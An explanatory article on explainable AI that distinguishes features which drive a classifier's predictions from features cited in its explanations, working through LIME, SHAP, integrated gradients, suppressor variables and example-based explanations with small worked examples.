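# Features that drive a classifier's predictions and features cited in its explanations

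## What it means for a feature to drive a prediction

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or scans that show a tumour and scans that don't. Most modern classifiers are trained, which means that a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples. The resulting program is usually too complicated for anyone to tell from those numbers why it sent a given message to the spam folder. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed methods that explain a prediction, most often by pointing to features of the input. A feature is any property of an input that can be present, absent or measured, such as a word, an image region or a tone.

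These explanations often cite the wrong features, and "wrong" needs a careful definition. A feature can change the classifier's output, appear more often in the inputs the classifier picks out, or be named in an explanation. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

### Scores, thresholds and predicted classes

Most classifiers first give the input a score for a class, often a number between 0 and 1, and then assign the class if the score passes a threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both emails count as spam if the threshold is 0.5. Raising it to 0.95 leaves only the first as spam, without changing the model or its scores. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual for the programming library scikit-learn, compares the first step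 to estimating the chance of rain and the second to deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5, but doctors who look for tumours may want a much lower one, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary test.

A predicted positive is a case that the classifier assigns to the class in question, and a predicted negative is a case that it doesn't, whether or not the classifier is correct. For example, a legitimate newsletter in the spam folder is a predicted positive, and someone studying how the filter works can learn as much from it as from real spam.

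A feature can change a score substantially without changing the predicted class. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions in words. Removing the ten most influential concepts from CLIP's representation of an image changed the predicted class for 845 of 5,000 images (16.9%), while removing ten random concepts changed it for 70. Removing the influential concepts also lowered the score far more than random removals did, even though about five images in six kept their class. A test that counts only changes of class would miss much of a feature's effect, so it is better to define influence by the score.

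### Two families of explanation

Feature attribution gives each feature of one input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Readers usually see these numbers as highlighted words or a heat map over an image. They usually take a positive number to mean that the feature pushed the score towards the class, and a negative number to mean that it pushed the score away. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which other input to compare with. They also warn against reading an attribution as the effect of changing the feature. Most methods compute something closer to an association, which equals that effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

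Example-based explanations show other cases instead of numbers. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes several kinds. A method may retrieve the training cases most similar to the input, the nearest case that the model put in a different class, the training cases that most influenced the model, or a few typical members of a class. None of these names a feature, so the viewer has to infer one from what the cases have in common. In the paper's example, two objects are both red and round, and the viewer may decide that colour matters while the model relies on shape.

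### Driving, association and citation

Suppose a mail filter scores a message 0.9 if it contains a link and 0.1 if it doesn't. The threshold is 0.5, and nothing else in the message affects the score. Someone runs an explanation tool on a message that offers a free gift and contains a link, and the tool highlights the word "free".

A driving feature is one whose change, with the rest of the input held as fixed as possible, changes the classifier's score. If f(x) is the score for input x, the effect of the feature on that input is

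$$f(x \text{ with the feature}) - f(x \text{ without the feature}).$$

For the link, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The plus sign means that a link makes the filter more likely to call the message spam. For the word "free", the difference is zero in every possible message.

An association is a difference in how often the feature occurs in the two groups that the classifier produces:

$$P(\text{feature} \mid \text{predicted positive}) - P(\text{feature} \mid \text{predicted negative}).$$

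Advertisers who write "free" tend to include a link as well, so "free" is more common among the messages that the filter flags. This association is real, but it depends partly on which messages the filter receives. If the same filter received a month of messages in which friends ask who is free on Friday, the association could vanish or turn negative.

A cited feature is simply one that an explanation names, highlights or suggests. Here it is the word "free".

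*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) uses ice cream and sunburn to illustrate the difference between a feature that drives a prediction and one that is only associated with it. Hot, sunny weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so they rise together even though ice cream doesn't cause sunburn. The paper reports the same pattern inside the language models BERT and T5. Methods for finding meaningful concepts in the models' internal activity often returned ones that barely changed the predictions when the researchers switched them off.

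A feature can also drive a classifier's predictions without being associated with them. Suppose that a different filter flags a message if it has a link or comes from a mailing list, but not both, and that half of all messages have a link and half come from a list, independently of each other. Adding or removing a link always changes a message's class. Yet half of the flagged messages have a link, and so do half of the others, so comparing the two groups one feature at a time would show no association. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use this pattern, known as exclusive or, in *Null importance* to show that a feature can look irrelevant alone and still matter once another feature is known.

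Duplicated features cause a different difficulty. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of a data set that records height in both centimetres and inches. A model may learn to use only one of the two columns, although both are equally associated with its predictions. Raskutti and colleagues extend this to two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value in the data. They compare a model that outputs x₂ with a model that outputs the average of x₁ and x₂. The models agree on every case in the data, so no number of such cases can show whether x₁ drives the output. An artificial input with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 distinguishes the models, because the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.

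A feature can also drive one prediction and not another. If the mail filter's rule is changed to flag any message with a link or an attached program, removing the link changes the prediction for a message that has only a link. It doesn't change the prediction for a message that has both, because the attachment is enough to get it flagged. Whether the link drives the predictions therefore depends on the message, so one has to specify a message or take an average over many. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines such an average as the expected score when the concept is set to present minus the expected score when it is set to absent. *CEBaB* (2022), a paper on measuring how concepts affect language classifiers, distinguishes this general effect from the effect on one particular input.

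A feature can decide every case and still have an average effect of zero. With the exclusive-or filter, a link raises the score of a message that doesn't come from a mailing list and lowers the score of one that does. Averaged over all messages, the two effects cancel.

### How an explanation can be wrong

The tool that highlights "free" makes two errors. It cites a feature the filter doesn't use, and it omits the link, the only feature the filter does use. Another tool might cite the link but get its direction wrong, presenting it as a sign of legitimate mail.

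*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an explanation that cites a feature the model doesn't use. The researchers trained a simple model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but deliberately left out body mass index. One widely used way of computing attributions still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with the features the model does have. Chen and colleagues don't consider this clearly a defect, since this kind of attribution can reveal that a lender's model is reconstructing a sensitive feature that was removed. But the attribution is wrong if it is meant to show what would change this model's output.

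Omissions are harder to catch than false citations, which give the reader something to test. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on attention weights, numbers inside a language model that many people read as a measure of each word's importance. Pruthi's team trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Someone who inspects the weights finds no trace of the bias and may conclude that the model is safe to use.

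Lyu and colleagues describe a simple check on the direction of a feature's effect. If an attribution gives a feature a positive number for some class, removing the feature should lower the model's confidence in that class. They caution that deleting words can leave nonsense behind, and confidence may fall because of the nonsense. A newsletter publisher who gets the direction wrong, and believes that links count as evidence of honest mail, will add more links, and more of the newsletters will end up as spam.

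### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers repeatedly confused the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A persuasive but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

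Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it. An explanation made by asking people which features they would use themselves would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. The highlighted word "free" in the spam example is close to this second extreme, because it looks right to people who expect spam to offer free things.

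Nobody can therefore check whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. Odd-looking explanations are no easier to judge. If a tool reports that a classifier of film reviews relies on "the" and "a", either the tool is wrong or the classifier has picked up a quirk of its training data.

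Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't show whether the cited features drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

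With the mail filter, one can compare the explanation with the rule. For a large trained model, no one has the rule written down, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, so how to validate faithfulness is still an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful everywhere. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, which seems more useful.

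### Important to the model or important in the world

Explanations often call a feature "important", which can mean either that a particular model relies on it or that it is predictive in itself. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns users that its measure describes only the first, so a feature that a bad model ignores may be very important to a good one.

Chen and colleagues show that the right sense of "drive" depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Using records from a lending site, the researchers trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and reset the top ones to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking gave credit only to features that the model uses. They then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug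 response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A biologist would want to find all 40 genes, but a model may use only one gene from a correlated group. For this purpose, the better ranking spread credit over correlated genes, including some that the model never used.

Changing a driving feature may change the applicant's score without changing the real outcome. People who act on an explanation usually hope to change both, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a genetic condition affects behaviour, and a model detects the condition from the behaviour. The behaviour is a driving feature in the full sense, so changing it will change the prediction, but the patient will still have the condition.

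## How feature-attribution scores are computed and when they point to the wrong feature

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are among the most widely used feature-attribution methods. Each compares the classifier's score for an input with its scores for altered versions of that input, and turns the differences into one number per feature. They alter the input in different ways, so they can give different numbers for the same prediction. All three work well on a simple rule, such as the mail filter that flags every message with a link. They can mislead when features interact, when the score rises and then falls as a feature increases, or when a feature contains only noise.

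### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

To explain the score of an email, LIME makes many copies of it, for example 5,000, and deletes a random selection of words from each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the scores. Copies that are closer to the original get a larger weight. LIME then fits a linear model, which predicts the score by adding up one number for each word that remains. It looks for the numbers that minimise

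$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. A limit on how many words may receive a number keeps the explanation short. For an image, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Suppose a message contains both a link and the word "free". The mail filter that responds only to links scores it 0.9 as written, 0.9 with "free" removed, 0.1 with the link removed and 0.1 with both removed. The linear model 0.1 + 0.8 × link + 0 × free fits all four scores exactly, so LIME correctly gives the link all the credit.

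LIME can also reveal shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of new posts correctly, but LIME attributed predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

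Ribeiro and colleagues describe limits of their own method. If the classifier's behaviour is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will describe it well. Switching patches of an image on and off also can't reveal a property of the whole image. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tone, no single patch is responsible.

### Shapley values and SHAP

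In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats features as the players and the classifier's score as the winnings. Features join the input one at a time, and each receives the change in score that occurs when it joins. That change may depend on which features are already there, so the Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

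$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

N is the set of all features, S is a set of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if its weights π(z) are replaced with a particular formula. One weighted regression can then estimate all the values.

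Most classifiers can't process an input with missing features, so the missing values have to be replaced. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over inputs that share the known values. In practice, their software usually replaces the missing values with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only if the features are independent. Averaging over matching inputs gave body mass index some of the credit in the health survey model that never used it.

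For a linear model with weight wᵢ on feature i, and with gaps filled as if features were independent, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \text{average of } x_i).$$

The sign of a SHAP value can differ from the direction of the feature's effect. Suppose a lender's model gives income a positive weight, so that more income always raises an applicant's score. An applicant who earns less than average still gets a negative SHAP value for income, and someone who concludes from it that more income would lower the score is wrong. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's value minus its average, which recovers the weight in this example.

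### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly. It is quick to compute for a neural network, but it only describes how the score behaves close to the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a score that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score is 1 higher than at x = 0.

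Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients.

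The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the input has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0 and gets no credit, even if it belongs to the object the classifier recognised. Several research groups have tried to improve the method by replacing the straight line with a curved path from an image-generating model. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found that curved paths gave no consistent benefit on three image data sets. Averaging straight-line results over several baselines of random noise worked better, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

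Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values attribute half to each number. A small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small increase in x₂ does not, which supports integrated gradients. But setting either number to zero reduces the output to zero, which supports the equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

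Supporters of Shapley values and integrated gradients often argue from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy their set. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms useful sanity checks but don't think they define a correct explanation.

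### What completeness leaves open

SHAP and integrated gradients share an axiom called completeness. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(\text{baseline}).$$

For SHAP, the last term is the average score over a set of background cases. Completeness is attractive if the score is a quantity to divide up, such as an insurance premium. But a feature's fair share of the score can differ greatly from how much the score changes when someone changes that feature.

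A filter that flags any message with a link (a) or an attached program (b) scores flagged messages 1 and all others 0, so f = a OR b. Suppose a message has both features and the baseline has neither. Whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2, and these sum to the total of 1, as completeness requires. Yet removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1.

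Integrated gradients also gives each feature 1/2 if one writes the rule as the smooth function a + b − ab. The plain gradient at this input is zero for both features, which matches the effect of removing either one alone. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the four versions of the message. With equal weights, each feature gets 1/2. Both scores approach zero as the weight on the version with neither feature shrinks.

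Completeness is even less informative when the classifier has only one feature, because that feature must then receive exactly f(x) − f(baseline). Consider two filters that look only at the number of links. Both score a message without links 0.1 and a message with four links 0.6, so in both the attribution for four links is +0.5. The first filter's score rises by 0.125 with each link. The second's rises to 0.9 at two links and then falls by 0.15 with each further link, perhaps because newsletters contain many. A fifth link would raise the first filter's score to 0.725 and lower the second's to 0.45, a difference that the +0.5 attribution does not show.

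### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem extends to models with many features and to every method that is both complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function and baseline values. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

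The theorem concerns a person who wants to decide between two descriptions of a model near some input, such as "the score rises as this feature increases" and "the score falls". This person sees only the attributions and may use any rule to decide. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. For any such rule,

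$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If the rule recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed success rate on rising models is at most 20%. Someone who ignored the model and randomly guessed "falls" 80% of the time would do equally well.

The proof generalises the example of the two filters. For any behaviour near the input and any number, one can build a model that uses only one feature, behaves that way near the input, and gives the feature that number as its attribution. Bending the model's curve up or down further away, where the baseline lies, makes f(x) minus the average baseline score equal the chosen number. The attribution equals this difference because the method is complete, and the other features don't influence it because the method is linear. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution,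 so any rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike.

The construction works only if the model is flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because attributions do reveal a linear model's behaviour.

Real models may rarely behave as awkwardly as a worst-case theorem allows, so Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients. The sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the direction of the model's response between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They varied individual features of test cases by up to a tenth of each feature's range and checked whether attributions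 could predict the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Their remedy is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs and examine the outputs. Their example has ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, that changing those features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. By the same formula, a single feature requires only five runs, so direct testing is practical when an explanation has already identified a feature to check. The changed inputs should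 still look like ones the model could plausibly receive.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use logic to criticise Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

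In one example, a classifier has three features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the classifier outputs x₂, and if x₁ is 0, it outputs x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee that output whatever the value of x₃, x₃ is irrelevant. But if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, x₃ has a Shapley value of 1/8, because the Shapley formula also averages over inputs in which x₁ is 0, where x₃ determines the output.

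For the input (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value of x₁ is zero even though x₁ is relevant by their definition. This case is less damaging because zero is the right score for someone who wants to know the effect of changing x₁ alone. That change makes the classifier output x₃ instead of x₂, but both are 1, so the prediction stays the same.

Huang and Marques-Silva searched systematically through small classifiers and found complete reversals of rank. In two classifiers with four features, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero.

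One study found that the SHAP software often misses the exact Shapley values it is meant to approximate. Across 3,200 predictions from six data sets, it ranked all the features correctly only 3.5% of the time. A misleading SHAP ranking can therefore come from the approximation as well as from the Shapley formula.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the label but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual, although age alone does not predict the disease.

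Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the simplest version of this situation. The true class is z, which is 1 or −1. The feature x₁ = z + n contains the class plus some noise n, and the feature x₂ = n contains only the noise. The classifier computes f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves exactly z. It predicts the positive class if f is above zero. If the noise is −2, 0 or 2, there are six possible cases:

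| z | n | x₁ | x₂ | f = x₁ − x₂ | Prediction | f with x₂ set to 0 | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | positive | −1 | **negative** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | positive | 3 | positive |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | negative | −3 | negative |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | negative | −1 | negative |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | negative | 1 | **positive** |

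The predicted positives and predicted negatives have the same x₂ values (−2, 0 and 2), so no comparison of x₂ between the two groups could reveal a difference. Yet setting x₂ to 0 changes the score in four of the six cases and flips the prediction in two.

SHAP gives x₁ a score of x₁ and x₂ a score of −x₂ here, because both features average zero. In the top row, x₁ gets −1 and x₂ gets +2. As a result, x₁, the only feature with any information about the class, appears to count against the correct answer, while x₂, which is pure noise, appears to be the reason for it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores.

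Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version with varying amounts of noise, and found that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

### Whether citing a suppressor is a mistake

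Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues consider the credit for x₂ a false positive. They argue that people who see a feature highlighted as important will assume it has a statistical association with the outcome. A doctor might reject a good model because it highlights something unrelated to the disease, and a scientist might pursue a link that doesn't exist. They also consider a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using that information to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

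Many researchers would reply that an attribution is supposed to describe the model, and the model plainly uses x₂. Bilodeau and colleagues judge attributions by whether they predict how the output responds to changed inputs, and by that standard x₂ deserves credit. Ragodos and colleagues also hold that these tools are for explaining models, not data. But they show that the worry about misreading is justified, since 42% of 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME drew conclusions about the data.

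Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question whether "using" a feature has a clear meaning when the model's output doesn't vary with it. In the table, changing the noise from −2 to 2 while z stays at 1 changes x₁ and x₂ together, but the output remains 1, so in that sense the noise has no effect. The two predictions flip only if someone changes the recorded value of x₂ without changing x₁.

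Both sides agree on the calculations but disagree about which change matters. Changing x₂ while x₁ stays fixed alters the score, so x₂ is a driving feature. An explanation of the model is therefore correct to cite x₂. This is useful to know because two of the six predictions would flip if the instrument that records x₂ failed and returned 0. It is a mistake, however, to conclude that x₂ indicates either class.

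One way to remove suppressors from explanations is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together. In the table, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear model near the input, as LIME does, and then uses nearby training cases to measure how each feature varies with that linear model's output. On artificial images with known correct answers, it highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than the other methods tested. However, it requires representative training data, and it gives a suppressor a score of zero even though editing the suppressor can flip the prediction.

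### A test on a language model's internal features

Researchers also apply attribution methods to features inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence in a film review is positive, and it was right 76% of the time.

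SHAP scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output, and the researchers averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences. They also increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared the SHAP scores with these effects using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect, ignoring its direction, and −0.054 with direction included, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's weights did much better with direction included, with a correlation of 0.410.

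SHAP may not have caused all of this. Its scores were computed for the probe, while the researchers measured effects in GPT-2 itself, and the two may use the features differently. Averaging the scores also removes information about direction. For a linear probe, the averaged score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so that difference is largely due to chance and its sign is nearly random. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used separate SHAP scores for each sentence, the correlation for direction was positive but weak, at 0.144 among active features.

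Another experiment used sentences edited so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. When a positive or negative clause was added to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When the only emotional word was deleted from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers also trained a small neural network as a probe, so that the attribution methods could produce different results. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none recovered the direction of the effects in GPT-2. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, since methods based on similar calculations can have the same errors.

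## What similar, influential and top-scoring examples can and cannot show

Showing examples instead of attribution scores means that nobody has to choose a baseline or divide a score among features. But readers still have to infer the relevant feature from the examples, and what they infer depends on how a program picked them.

### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of layers. The list at a late layer, h(x), is the network's internal representation of the input x. A nearest-neighbour explanation measures the distance

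$$d(x,z) = \sqrt{\sum_j \bigl(h_j(x) - h_j(z)\bigr)^2}$$

between x and each training case z, and shows the closest cases. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used this method on ResNet-34, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each photograph they retrieved the three nearest training images from the class that the network had predicted. They measured distance at the last of four main stages because that worked best in a pilot study, and another stage could have given different neighbours.

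The search covers only the predicted class, so the three pictures it returns are not evidence that the label is correct. A photograph that the network wrongly labels "lorikeet" still comes with three pictures of lorikeets.

A viewer who notices that all three birds have green wings may conclude that green wings drove the prediction. But the birds may also share a pose, a branch and a blurred background, and any of these could have made them close. The feature that makes two cases close may not affect the score at all. Suppose a mail filter represents each message by its number of links and its amount of sales talk from 0 to 10, but its score depends only on the links. If a flagged message has one link and sales talk of 8, a message with three links and sales talk of 8 is at distance 2. A message with one link and sales talk of 3 is at distance 5, although it gets the same score as the flagged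 message. The nearest neighbours will all be pushy advertisements, even though sales talk has no effect on the score, because the distance treats both numbers alike while the last step of the classifier gives them different weights.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tried to narrow the choice with a program that finds the region of an image that matters most to the prediction, then searches the 50 nearest neighbours for the most similar region that also matters to the prediction. When a network labelled a zebra "fence", the program highlighted blue background and grassy fields, which suggested that the network had learned to associate them with fences. The researchers tested one version by covering the regions it selected in the training images and training the network further. On bird photographs, accuracy fell to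 46%, compared with 62% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy was 66% with the selected regions covered and 68% with random ones covered, so the selected regions mattered little more than random ones.

Prototypes are typical members of a class, such as a standard handwritten "1". A prototype-based explanation justifies a prediction by the input's similarity to them. The classifier may not use every feature that is typical of a class, though readers may assume it does. For example, a typical spam message contains both a link and the word "free", but the filter may respond to only one of them. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes networks that calculate their predictions from similarities to learned prototypes. In these networks the prototypes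 do affect the prediction, but a viewer still has to guess which aspect of the similarity matters. The paper also cites attacks that change such a network's explanation without changing its prediction.

### Influential training cases

Influence functions rank training cases by their effect on the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses them to estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one training case had been missing. Removing each case in turn and retraining the model would answer this directly, but it would take far too long.

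The calculation uses the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a case. If z is one of n training cases, removing it changes the loss on a test case by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes when the model's internal numbers change slightly. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how sharply that average loss curves as those numbers change. A positive result means that the model would do worse on the test case without z. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers. In that paper, a positive score means that removing z should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

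The approximation can be checked on a small model that predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, with half the squared error as its loss. The training parcels took 1, 1, 1 and 5 days, so the model learns to predict the average, 2 days. H is 1, and the gradient for a parcel is the prediction minus the true time. The estimated effect of removing the five-day parcel is therefore (2 − 5)/4 = −0.75 days, while retraining without it would lower the prediction by a full day. For a one-day parcel, the estimate is +0.25 days and the true change is +0.33. The estimates improve as the training set grows, because each case makes up a smaller part of it.

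Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took a misclassified image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, then retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes matched closely. Their method assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks, but Koh and Liang found that an adapted version still gave useful estimates.

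An influential training example does not have to resemble the input. Koh and Liang studied a classifier that separates 1s from 7s and found a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7. A person would recognize both images as 7s, but the model treated them as very different.

The formula estimates the effect of removing a whole training case, including its label, so even when an influential case resembles the input, the score doesn't show whether the feature they share mattered. A low score can also mislead. If a filter learned its main rule, that links mean spam, from fifty nearly identical messages, removing one of them would change almost nothing. Koh and Liang also derived a version that estimates the effect of changing part of a training case, which comes closer to identifying a feature.

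### Class outliers

In the parcel example, the five-day parcel has three times the influence of any other, because the model predicts it worst. Koh and Liang noted that training cases with a high loss also have more influence in classifiers, so unusual cases can dominate.

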